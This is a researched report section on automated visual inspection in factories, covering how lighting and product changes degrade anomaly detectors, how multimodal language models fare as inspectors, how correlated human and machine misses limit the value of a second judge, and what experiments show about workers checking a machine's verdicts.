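Distribution shift can make a system worse without any change to its software, but the size of the effect varies widely. Lighting explains only part of the poor MVTec AD 2 results, since INP-Former scored just 68.2% even under regular lighting. Underexposed pictures lowered its score by another 4 points, while overexposed ones made little difference. Each comparison used few good items, so small differences may be due to chance.

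Some methods did far worse on some products when the lighting changed. In results that Roming and colleagues compiled, EfficientAD, another anomaly detector, scored 15.0% on rice under the original lighting and 0.5% under mixed lighting. Their own method fell by only 3 points on average. They had randomly brightened or darkened the training pictures by up to 20%, which may have helped.

Changing the background can also make detectors perform worse. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures without changing the products or defects. The scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and their ranking sometimes changed.

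The largest failures came from a change of product. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested a version of INP-Former trained on one collection of products on others without retraining it. It scored 69.2% on MVTec AD and 51.5% on VisA, and the VisA score is almost the same as guessing. Retraining about 5% of the model on defect-free examples of the new products raised the scores to 98.2% and 94.4%. A plant that changes products can therefore recover most of the lost performance if someone realises the system needs retraining.

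None of these tests covers a new supplier or dust on the lens. Shinier parts from a new supplier would probably have much the same effect as a change in lighting. Dust may be harder to notice because it builds up gradually, so no single day's results look wrong.

### Multimodal language models as inspectors

A multimodal language model accepts pictures and text together. A plant can show it pictures of a good part and a new part, ask whether the new one is defective, and get an answer with an explanation. This could work on the first day of production, before anyone has collected training pictures.

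The standard test is MMAD, a set of multiple-choice questions about industrial pictures. In September 2026, Yeh, Chang and colleagues reported in *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* that a model they had trained for inspection averaged 87.1%, just above the 86.7% of human experts. But that average includes questions about what the object is and what a defect looks like. On whether the item was defective, the model scored 75.4% and the experts 95.0%. The model made up the difference on easier tasks, such as naming the object.

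Two older general-purpose models in the same comparison, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, averaged only 74.9% and 77.0%. They scored 68.6% and 72.7% on whether the item was defective. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticizes the test because its multiple-choice questions do not resemble the open-ended ones people ask in real inspection.

In *MMR-AD*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each general-purpose model a picture of a good item for comparison and asked directly whether a second item had a defect. The table shows the results on VisA.

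| | Detection rate | Share of rejected items that were defective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 89.1% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| PatchCore | 80.3% | 90.7% | 83.0% |

GPT-5 missed far fewer defects than PatchCore, but only because it rejected most items. Its figures imply that it rejected roughly 70% of the good ones, against about 10% for PatchCore. Counting both missed defects and false rejections, GPT-5's d′ is about 1 and PatchCore's is about 2. The comparison somewhat favours PatchCore, because it had trained on good examples of each product and Yao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave it the best result. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

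The model sometimes correctly rejected an item without finding the defect. GPT-5 located only 31% of the defective areas on VisA, even though Yao and colleagues accepted any box that overlapped the true area by at least 10%. A repair worker who relied on those boxes would often look in the wrong place.

These models make such mistakes partly because they can miss fine visual detail. *AD-Copilot* (2026) points out that the models process each picture separately and can compare two pictures only through language, so small differences get lost. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Logic and Local Search*, also blame limited picture resolution. Training a model to explain defects can make its decisions worse, so a fluent description of a defect is weak evidence that the defect exists. *InspectorGPT* (2026) notes that a model called JUDO was 20 points better than its base model at describing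 defects, but 6 points worse at telling good items from defective ones.

A general-purpose model also lacks the plant's specification, so it can't tell which differences matter. Yao and colleagues gave their own inspection model a list of each product's known defects and told it to ignore other minor differences. Its accuracy on VisA rose from 74.9% to 79.0%.

### From benchmark to factory

Defects are far more common in benchmarks than on production lines. About 78% of the pictures in the MMR-AD collection show a defective item. On a line where one part in 1,000 is defective, a detector as good as INP-Former on MVTec AD, with a 90% detection rate and 0.5% false rejects, would still reject five or six good parts for each defective part it caught.

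Benchmark results also tend to leave out the hardest part of setting up a system, which is choosing the threshold. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Some researchers who need one have picked the value that works best on the test pictures, but a plant cannot do this because it does not know in advance which parts are defective. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) criticises the lack of separate data for making such choices, and warns that near-perfect scores on MVTec AD may not reflect real industrial conditions. Yao and colleagues removed pictures with incorrect or ambiguous labels from their collection, which makes the test fairer, but a factory still has to decide what to do with borderline parts.

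In other ways, inspection is easier in a factory than on a benchmark. A plant usually inspects a few known products, and it can fix the camera in place, shield it from daylight and choose lamps that make the likely defects stand out. Neither a poor score on MVTec AD 2 nor a high score on MVTec AD establishes whether a system will work on a particular line, so the plant has to measure both error rates on its own parts and keep checking for drift.

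### One fault, many items

The biggest difference between machine and human errors is how they repeat. Human inspectors have blind spots in common, but their attention also varies from hour to hour and from person to person, so a kind of defect that gets past one inspector on Monday may not get past another on Tuesday. If a machine has a badly set limit, a gap in its training data or a smear on its lens, the same fault affects every item that depends on it. Copying the software to other lines copies the fault as well. If no later check catches the defects:

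escapes = defective items per day that the fault lets through × days until somebody notices

How soon someone notices a fault depends on the type of error it causes. A fault that causes false rejects fills the reject bin within hours, and someone will probably investigate. A fault that causes misses makes the line appear to run better than usual, because fewer parts are rejected.

Tesla's 2026 recall of the Model Y shows how long such a fault can last. US law requires each vehicle to carry a certification label, which includes its weight limits. Tesla used an automated vision-scanning tool to check for this label. On 17 April 2026, a routine internal audit at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, found a vehicle without one. Tesla investigated and found that the tool was "performing inconsistently", according to its filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall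 Report 26V315*, 2026).

The recall covers 14,575 vehicles. Tesla estimated that 45% of them, about 6,600, lacked the label, and each of those was an escape. Without the label, owners might overload the vehicle and increase the risk of a crash. By mid-May Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the problem. It offered to inspect every recalled vehicle and add any missing label for free.

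The filing and Tesla's *Missing Model Y Certification Label Recall* both give a start date of 17 November 2024, so the affected vehicles were built over about 17 months. If the missing labels were spread evenly over that time, about 13 unlabelled vehicles left the factories each day. Quartz, however, reported that the tool had failed to detect missing labels for nearly six months, starting in November 2025. The filing does not explain why the labels were missing or what was wrong with the tool. Checking for a label is among the simplest tasks in machine vision, so even a system doing an easy task can have a long-lasting fault.

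Tesla could correct the fault quickly once it knew about it. The Fremont team repaired the tool on the day of the audit and added manual checks that each vehicle had the correct label. The Texas factory began manual checks on 21 April but did not repair its tool until 7 May. The recall covers no vehicles built after 21 April, so for those 16 days Tesla was evidently relying on people to catch what the Texas tool might miss.

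## Do people and machines miss the same defects?

People and machines make mistakes for different reasons, which suggests that each could catch what the other misses. The table compares their error profiles.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| How errors repeat | Attention varies from hour to hour and from person to person, but nearly everyone finds some types of defect hard | One fault affects every similar item, on every line that runs the same software |
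| Rare defects | People become less ready to reject | A fixed threshold stays where it is, but engineers have few examples for training |
| Novel defects | People may recognise a defect that nobody has described, but researchers have rarely tested this | Rules and classifiers often pass them; anomaly detectors can flag them if they change the picture enough |
| Fatigue | Likely in monotonous work, though some inspectors hold steady for half a day | None, but lamps fade and lenses get dirty |
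| Changed lighting | People adapt to ordinary changes | The effect ranges from slight to near-total failure, depending on the method and the product |
| Ability to explain | People can describe a mark and investigate its cause, sometimes wrongly | Rules point to a measurement; anomaly detectors give a score; language models give fluent but unreliable reasons |

People may have less of an advantage with novel defects than many assume. *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision*, an undated article from an automation industry association, estimates that people looking for specific faults on a complex circuit board find about 90% of them but will probably miss any other kind of anomaly. The association has an interest in selling machines, but its prediction fits the way inspectors work from a list of known faults.

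How people and machines differ in handling lighting also depends on the machine. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 people with 58 vision models at naming everyday objects in distorted pictures. One distortion divided the picture into a grid and changed the brightness of alternate cells, and the best model did far better on it than the best person. The strongest models had learned from enormous collections of web images. An anomaly detector trained on only a few hundred pictures of good parts can still fail when someone changes a lamp.

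People and machines can miss the same defect even if they tend to make different kinds of errors. A tired inspector and a low-resolution camera, for example, can pass the same hairline crack for unrelated reasons. A plant needs to know how often both fail on the same item to know what it gains by using both.

### How much a second judge adds

Suppose a person misses a share p of defective items and a machine misses a share q. If the two fail independently, both miss a share pq. If they tend to fail on the same items, the share is larger:

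share missed by both = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here r is the error correlation. The formula comes from scoring each miss as 1 and each detection as 0. The standard deviation of the person's scores is then √(p(1 − p)), and the machine's is √(q(1 − q)). Multiplying r by both standard deviations gives the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds pq.

If a person misses 20% of defective items and a machine misses 10%, both will miss the same item 2% of the time when their misses are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses adds 3.6 percentage points (0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.036), so together they miss 5.6% of defective items.

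| Error correlation | Missed by both | Share of the machine's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 44% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 0% |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest correlations possible with these two miss rates. At 0.67, the person misses everything the machine misses, so adding the person catches no more defects. Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly triples the joint misses compared with independent errors. The person still catches 80% of all defective items, but only 44% of those the machine let through, which are the only ones where the person's help matters.

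### The price in false rejects

The joint miss rate applies only if the plant rejects an item whenever either judge objects. That rule also combines their false rejects. If the person wrongly rejects 2% of good items and the machine 3%, and these errors are independent, the plant wrongly rejects 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. Positive correlation lowers this rate because more of their false rejects fall on the same items. At a correlation of 0.3, the rate would be 4.2%.

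In a batch of 100,000 parts with 100 defective ones, the machine alone would miss 10 defective parts and wrongly reject about 3,000 good ones. If the person's false rejects are independent of the machine's, adding the person would lead to about 1,940 more good parts being rejected. If their misses are also independent, the person would catch eight of the 10 defective parts the machine missed, with about 240 more good parts rejected for each one caught. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the person would catch only four or five, with about 440 more good parts rejected for each.

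A plant could also catch more defects by lowering the machine's threshold, without paying for a second judge. In the signal detection model with equal bell curves, this machine has a d′ of about 3.2. If the plant lowered the threshold until the machine alone wrongly rejected 4.9% of good items, it would detect about 93.5% of defective ones. Person and machine together detect 98% if their misses are independent, but only 94.4% if their misses have a correlation of 0.3. That correlation reduces the second judge's advantage over lowering the threshold from about 4.5 percentage points to about 0.9.

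Requiring both judges to object has the opposite effect. If their errors are independent, false rejects fall to 0.06%, but the plant misses 28% of defective items, more than either judge would miss alone.

### What the one direct industrial comparison found

In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983), Drury and Sinclair had inspectors examine 162 metal cylinders, then ran the same cylinders through a prototype inspection device. See and colleagues identify the task as the inspection of roller bearings for jet engines. For each of four fault types, Drury and Sinclair plotted the device's detection rate against its false reject rate at different thresholds. They compared each inspector with this curve so that a strict inspector would not look better than the device merely because of a different threshold.

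The inspectors performed significantly better than the device. The device found most of the faults but was less consistent than people at sorting them into acceptable and rejectable. People, by contrast, are more likely to fail at finding faults than at judging them. In a later account of the study, Drury wrote that neither unaided people nor total automation had been effective.

This is encouraging for having the machine search and the person judge, though that division depends on the task. But the findings date from 1983, and today's devices may have different weaknesses. The findings also concern how well people and machines each performed overall, which does not determine how many faults both would miss.

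Hardly any published data from real factories shows how often a person and a machine miss the same defective part. Plants do measure agreement between inspectors, but this is a poor substitute, because two inspectors could agree on 99% of parts and still miss exactly the same defects. Quality Magazine describes a case in which two appraisers gave the same verdict on 26 of 35 parts, or 74%, and warns that such figures overstate reliability when most parts are good.

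Measuring overlap takes many defective parts. In the worked example, 100 defective parts would produce an average of two joint misses if the errors were independent, and between five and six if their correlation were 0.3. Independent errors would still produce five or more joint misses about one time in 20. If a plant treated five or more as a warning sign, it would miss a correlation of 0.3 about a third of the time. At a defect rate of one in 1,000, the plant would need 100,000 parts to collect 100 defective ones, unless it used a prepared set.

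### Error consistency in vision research

Vision scientists have measured overlap in far more detail, though with everyday objects instead of manufactured parts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both judges are right or both are wrong about a picture. κ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures. In the example with joint misses of 5.6%, the person and machine agree on 81.2% of defective items. Independent judges would agree on 74%, so κ is 0.28, close to the error correlation of 0.3.

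Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, the κ between people averaged 0.33, while the κ between people and ResNet-50, a standard neural network, was 0.07. The κ between two networks with quite different designs was 0.71. Two machines with that much overlap make a poor pair, because if each missed 10% of items, about 7.4% of items would get past both.

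Newer models overlap more with people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average κ of 0.43 between people and 0.26 to 0.31 between people and three leading models. These averages cover 17 sets of pictures, so the rise from 0.07 partly reflects a different test. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4, depending on the model, and concluded that better performance had not made models more human-like. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) likewise finds that a model's accuracy and its agreement with people's answers diverge when it names objects from silhouettes.

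Blurring the pictures raised one model's κ from 0.28 to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy by six percentage points. Wolff and colleagues explain that the eye also loses fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. They wanted models that resemble people, but a plant looking for a second judge wants one that judges differently from a person. Their result suggests that a machine is most useful beside a person when it uses detail the person cannot see.

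These laboratory values may not hold on a production line, because naming a dog in a distorted picture is unlike finding a scratch, and inspectors usually have more than a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues expect random lapses to make up a larger share of people's errors with longer viewing, which would reduce the overlap. The estimates are also noisy, a problem that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses. Still, they make 0.3 a plausible figure for planning and give no support for assuming zero.

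### Why the same defects get past both

Some defects are harder to detect than others, which makes judges' misses correlate even if the judges never influence each other. The IBM chip inspectors, for example, missed from 6% to 56% of faults, depending on the type.

Suppose a fifth of defects are hard for people to find. A person misses 80% of the hard defects and 5% of the rest, or 20% overall. A machine misses 30% of the hard defects and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 5% of all defects get past both, and the error correlation is 0.25. Now suppose a second machine finds every hard defect but misses 12.5% of the others. It also misses 10% overall, but only 0.5% of defects get past both it and the person, a tenth as many as with the first machine. A plant that compared only the machines' overall miss rates would see no difference between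 them.

Misses by people and machines become even more correlated when both judge the same image. If a crack has no contrast in an X-ray, neither a person nor a program can find it there, and the same is true of a camera picture checked on a screen. An inspector who holds the part has other evidence. Robohub describes inspectors turning a part as they look, blowing on a black dot to see whether it is dust, or testing it with a fingernail. Moving that inspector to a screen may speed up the work, but it makes the second judgment much less independent. A second camera angle, different lighting or an electrical test would add evidence that the first picture lacks.

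An unclear or wrong standard can also make people and machines miss the same defects. If the written limit for a scratch is too generous, an inspector who follows it and a machine programmed with it will accept the same bad parts. Their records will agree, and nobody will count those parts as misses until a customer complains.

Human and machine errors can be most strongly linked when the machine is trained on the inspectors' own labels. Klein (2026), writing for the inspection company Zetamotion, argues in *Automated Visual Inspection* that the best systems capture expert judgment and apply it consistently across parts and shifts. This consistency is valuable when inspectors' judgments vary from day to day. But the machine also copies the inspectors' systematic errors, which the same inspectors would be unlikely to catch. Labels based on electrical tests, customer returns or cut-open parts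 would not pass on those errors in the same way.

### Is a second person any better?

Many plants already use two inspectors in a row, so the practical alternative to a machine is often another person. Two inspections that each catch 90% of defects together catch 99% only if their misses are independent. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* rightly calls the usual 99% calculation a widespread misconception, but its claim that repetition does not improve detection at all is too strong. A second inspection helps to the extent that misses vary from one inspection to the next.

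The IBM chip study allows a rough estimate of how much they vary. Inspectors missed 23% of faulty chips, so two independent looks would have missed about 5% of them. But inspectors made the same decision on 97% of all chips on a second look. Since 18% of the chips were faulty, an inspector would have missed about 15% of the faulty ones both times even if every changed decision had concerned a faulty chip. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) describes the general pattern as a "built-in" similarity between items in one inspector's work when there is no statistical supervision.

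Inspectors differ in the errors they make, but perhaps not by much. All nine IBM inspectors agreed on 79% of the chips, when they would have agreed on roughly 70% if their errors had been independent. In See's study, sending doubtful parts to a second inspector was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

A person who inspects second also has a harder job, because fewer of the parts are defective. If 1% of parts are defective and the first inspector removes 80% of those, only about 0.2% of the parts that reach the second are defective. People detect a smaller share of defects as defects become rarer, and *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) identifies this "fault rate effect" as a limit on reinspection. A machine with a fixed threshold does not have this problem, which is one reason to place it after a person.

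If the laboratory values of κ also held in inspection, about 5.6% of defects would get past both a person who misses 20% and a machine that misses 10% (κ = 0.28). With a second person who also misses 10% in place of the machine, the figure would be about 7.6% (κ = 0.43). A machine is therefore probably the better partner, as long as it does not rely on the inspectors' labels and has a different view of the part. The advantage is moderate, and the evidence for it comes from outside industry.

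### When a combination beats either judge alone

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a useful machine. It should rarely spoil an answer the person had right, and often correct one the person had wrong.

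Rejecting every item that either the person or the machine flags meets both conditions for defective items. The machine can't cancel a correct rejection, and in the worked example it catches 90% of the defects the person misses if their errors are independent, or 72% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. For good items, the rule fails the second condition because the machine can never reverse the person's rejection of a good part. If a plant's main concern is waste, it needs a different rule, such as a third check on disputed parts.

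Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from a machine whose accuracy they do not know. In their basic model, each makes a noisy estimate of the same quantity, which in a factory might be the depth of a scratch. The person can guarantee an improvement only if

γ < δ × v

Here δ is the lowest covariance the person thinks possible between the machine's estimate and the truth, and γ is the highest they think possible between the machine's errors and their own. The share of variation in the person's estimates that is error is v. If the errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, any machine with some minimum accuracy passes the test. If they are positively related, the machine has to be more accurate or the person less so. A good inspector, with a small v, therefore gains from an unfamiliar machine only if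 the two share very little error.

Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A second set of estimates is much more likely to help when the person knows how both sets relate to the truth, because almost any new information is then useful. This is a strong reason to test the inspector and the machine on the same parts, whose condition is already known, before relying on the pair.

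Useful information can lead to worse judgments when people treat two pieces of evidence as independent even though they share a source, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose 1% of parts are defective, and a dark streak in a picture multiplies the odds of a defect by ten. An inspector who sees the streak should put the chance of a defect at about 9%. If the machine then flags the part because of the same streak, the flag adds no information. An inspector who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by ten again and arrives at about 50%. The same mistake makes a part look safer than it is when the inspector and the machine both rely on one clean-looking picture.

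*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how a machine's advice affects people who neglect correlation, meaning that they treat the advice as independent of what they already know. When the person and machine share little information, the advice still helps. With moderate overlap, it makes the person's decisions worse unless the machine is accurate enough. When the overlap is high, either the person or the machine should decide alone. In all three cases, a machine that keeps improving eventually does better alone than a person who never learns to use its advice properly. The model builds on experiments showing that people neglect correlation in other settings, but the paper does not test inspectors.

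A plant can avoid double counting by having the person and the machine decide separately and combining their verdicts with a fixed rule. This still depends on the person searching as carefully as they would alone. In Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), people inspecting circuit boards with a robot partner found an average of 3.3 defects on five occasions, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

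## What happens when a person checks the machine's verdict?

A plant can combine two separate verdicts by a fixed rule, or it can have the machine inspect each item first and let a person make the final decision after seeing the machine's verdict. In the second case, the person's judgment is no longer independent of the machine's.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. An inspector may pass a defective part because the machine passed it, or reject a good part because the machine flagged it. Complacency, a drop in attention, often causes these errors, because an inspector who expects the machine to find the defects searches less. Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that was right, either because they distrust it or because they sincerely searched for the defect it found and couldn't find it.

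*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment on automation bias in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters read CVs less carefully and performed worse with a good AI assistant than with a deliberately imperfect one. If inspectors behave like those recruiters, a better machine will miss fewer defects, but the inspector will catch a smaller share of those it misses.

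### The Siemens experiment

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this arrangement at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience, each judged the same 200 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a wrong or missing component. The workers had about ten seconds per board and could compare it with a picture of a faultless one.

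The machine was an anomaly detector trained on 200 other pictures of good boards. It gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the machine could be wrong, but not how often. Twenty-two workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that differed most from a good board.

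The table compares both groups with the machine working alone at a threshold score of 90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of good items accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The workers' false reject rates follow from the other two figures.

| | Machine alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
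| Detection rate | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| False reject rate | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Correct machine verdicts overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong machine verdicts overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The workers who saw only the score made more errors of both kinds than the machine they were checking. On these boards, the plant would have done better to let the machine decide alone.

Automation bias explains very little of that loss. The machine gave only five wrong verdicts (two misses and three false rejects), and the workers with the bare score corrected most of them. The loss came from workers overruling correct verdicts. The average worker overruled about 13 of the 195 correct ones, which accounts for roughly 95% of that worker's errors.

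A worker who sees only a score doesn't know where on the board to look. If a board scores 70 and the worker finds nothing wrong after a few seconds, passing it seems reasonable. Most of the misses probably happened this way, because the machine had flagged at least four of the five defective boards that the average worker in this group missed.

The heatmap helped workers accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones without slowing them down. Nineteen of the 26 workers who had it did better than the machine alone. Their average advantage was small and came entirely from fewer false rejects, since their detection rate was practically the same as the machine's.

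The comparison between the two groups is fairly reliable. Senoner and colleagues estimated the heatmap's benefit at 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. They excluded eight of the 56 workers, mostly because they ran out of time, but including everyone gives a difference of about eight points.

The results also show that giving the worker the final say can let more defective boards through. Workers with the bare score missed 18% of the defective boards. If the plant had instead rejected every board that either the machine or the worker flagged, it would have missed at most 2.4%, and false rejects would have risen from 4.8% to at most 6.6%. The workers might have judged differently under that rule, but the gap in misses is large.

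When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with 430 non-experts, they added a group that worked without the machine, which the factory study had lacked. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without help, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The machine improved people's work a great deal, but every group stayed well below the 95.6% that the machine reached alone. A plant that only compares its inspectors before and after installing a machine would not notice that the machine does better without them.

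### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The Siemens results are averages, so they don't show what happens when a heatmap points to the wrong part of a defective board. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, deliberately created such errors. They showed 30 people, recruited through a university, pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars. In the faulty moulds, one bar had a small fracture.

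Before each picture, the participants saw a message with the machine's verdict on whether the mould was faulty. They then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The machine was a simulation, which let the researchers control how often it was wrong and in what way.

One of its errors was a misplaced highlight. The verdict of "faulty" was correct, but the box surrounded an intact bar and the fracture was elsewhere. This can happen with real software because the method that draws the highlight is often separate from the one that produces the verdict. The table shows how often participants misjudged the mould in this experiment, the second and harder of two.

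| What the machine got right or wrong | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "faulty", highlight on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Correct "faulty", highlight misplaced | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, so no highlight | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Falsely called an intact mould "faulty" | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correct "okay", so no highlight | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Participants saw no boxes in the verdict-only half, so the 29.3% there comes from moulds that looked to them like any other correctly flagged mould. Only the changes in the top two rows were larger than chance would readily explain.

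Eye-tracking showed why the misplaced box did so much harm. With the misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box, and they looked at the fracture in only 54% of trials, compared with 75%. Their total response times hardly changed because they also spent time examining the box, so a supervisor could not have detected the problem by timing them.

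Many participants apparently checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the machine was wrong about the whole mould. They relied too much on the machine's highlight and not enough on its verdict, and would have been right every time if they had accepted the verdict without checking.

The same shortcut worked well when the machine falsely rejected an intact mould. Participants checked the box, saw nothing wrong and accepted the mould about a second sooner than they did without a box, with no loss of accuracy. But a box with no fault in it looks the same whether the mould is intact or has a fault elsewhere.

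Participants showed ordinary automation bias when the machine missed a fracture. Without highlights, they overlooked 43% of the fractures when the machine's verdict was "okay", compared with about 32% when it was "faulty". They still found more than half of the fractures the machine had missed, so they had not stopped checking.

Correct highlights lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points, and misplaced ones raised it by 24.8. If people always responded this way, highlights would reduce misses among correctly flagged items as long as fewer than about 55% of the highlights were misplaced. Some current software might exceed that limit, since GPT-5 located only 31% of defective areas in the benchmark described earlier. Even a low overall rate of misplaced highlights can hide a serious problem if they all occur on items with one type of defect, because inspectors would then keep missing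 that type.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Highlights helped on average in both studies. Across all trials in the chocolate experiment, they cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, even though the machine's verdict or highlight was wrong 30% of the time. Müller and colleagues found the harm because they separated the trials by what the machine had done. Senoner and colleagues did not report how often a heatmap missed the defect on a correctly flagged board, so their average could include a few such cases.

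Misplaced highlights were probably rarer at Siemens than in the chocolate experiment, where the researchers deliberately put the highlight and the fracture in different places in 10% of all trials. The Siemens machine compared each board with pictures of good ones, and the heatmap coloured the places that differed. The score and the heatmap therefore had closely related sources, so a low score should usually have come with a visible patch of colour near the cause.

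The displays also differed. A heatmap covers the whole picture and can show several suspicious areas at different strengths, while a single box suggests that only one place matters. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work on X-ray images in which full circles, compared with broken outlines, made people better at finding targets inside the circle but worse at finding targets outside it. Nobody has compared a heatmap and a box on the same factory task, so it is unclear how much this difference matters.

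The Siemens workers also found it easier to check the machine. They had a faultless board beside each picture and about twice as much time as the chocolate inspectors, who had no reference picture in the harder experiment. A worker who sees colour on a resistor can compare it with the same resistor on the good board and quickly decide whether it is a defect.

Experience seems to have mattered more for catching the machine's errors than for benefiting from the heatmap. The heatmap improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for non-experts and 7.7 points for factory workers. But non-experts with a heatmap overruled only 79% of the machine's wrong verdicts, compared with 97% for the workers.

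Even experts may struggle when the images are harder to judge. Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays, for which no faultless reference picture is possible. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists who saw it overruled only 51% of the machine's wrong verdicts, while those who saw only the score overruled 58%. The heatmap group's gain came from following correct verdicts more often.

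Defects appeared in 14% of the Siemens pictures and about 66% of the chocolate moulds, far higher rates than on most production lines. The low-prevalence effect suggests that inspectors on a real line would be more likely to dismiss a warning and less likely to search for defects after the machine marks an item "okay".

### Defects the machine does not flag

In both experiments, people looked at every item, including those the machine had passed. Some plants are moving away from this. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Silverline, a Turkish kitchen appliance maker. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of a cooker hood, and software marks suspected defects on the operator's screen and sounds an alert. The operator checks the marked regions and decides whether to accept the hood.

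In the pilot, the time to check each hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators reported significantly lower mental demand, although some felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the software.

Eye-tracking also recorded an 82% drop in visual checking. The paper describes this in one place as a drop in how often operators looked at the product and in another as a drop in how long they looked at it. These figures could differ considerably if the length of each look changed. Either way, operators examined the hoods much less than before, which was an aim of the design because the company wanted to reduce eye strain.

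The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the illuminated button icons for defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this acceptable for a pilot because an operator verifies every flagged region. That is a good answer to false alarms, but it does nothing about defects the software fails to flag. If the operator examines only flagged regions, then:

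detection rate of the pair = detection rate of the machine × share of its correct flags that the operator confirms

An operator who checks only the items a machine flags can remove false or correct flags but never sees the defects the machine missed. If the machine flags 90% of defects and the operator confirms 95% of those, together they detect 85.5%, so adding the operator raises the miss rate from 10% to 14.5%.

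Silverline's operators may still notice some unflagged defects, since they did not entirely stop looking at the hoods. The station also tests electrical safety and checks for unusual sounds, which could reveal a faulty motor but not a scratch. Ünal and colleagues report neither the software's detection rate nor how many defects got through before and after the change. The pilot therefore shows that the new station is faster and less tiring, but not whether it catches as many defects.

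An operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms on the button icons may start dismissing every flag in that area, including one for a real scratch. Correcting the false alarms may therefore raise the detection rate more than one would expect from the 85% figure.

### Results from other kinds of work

The Siemens workers who saw only the score fit a wider pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from fields including medicine and image classification. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

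The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

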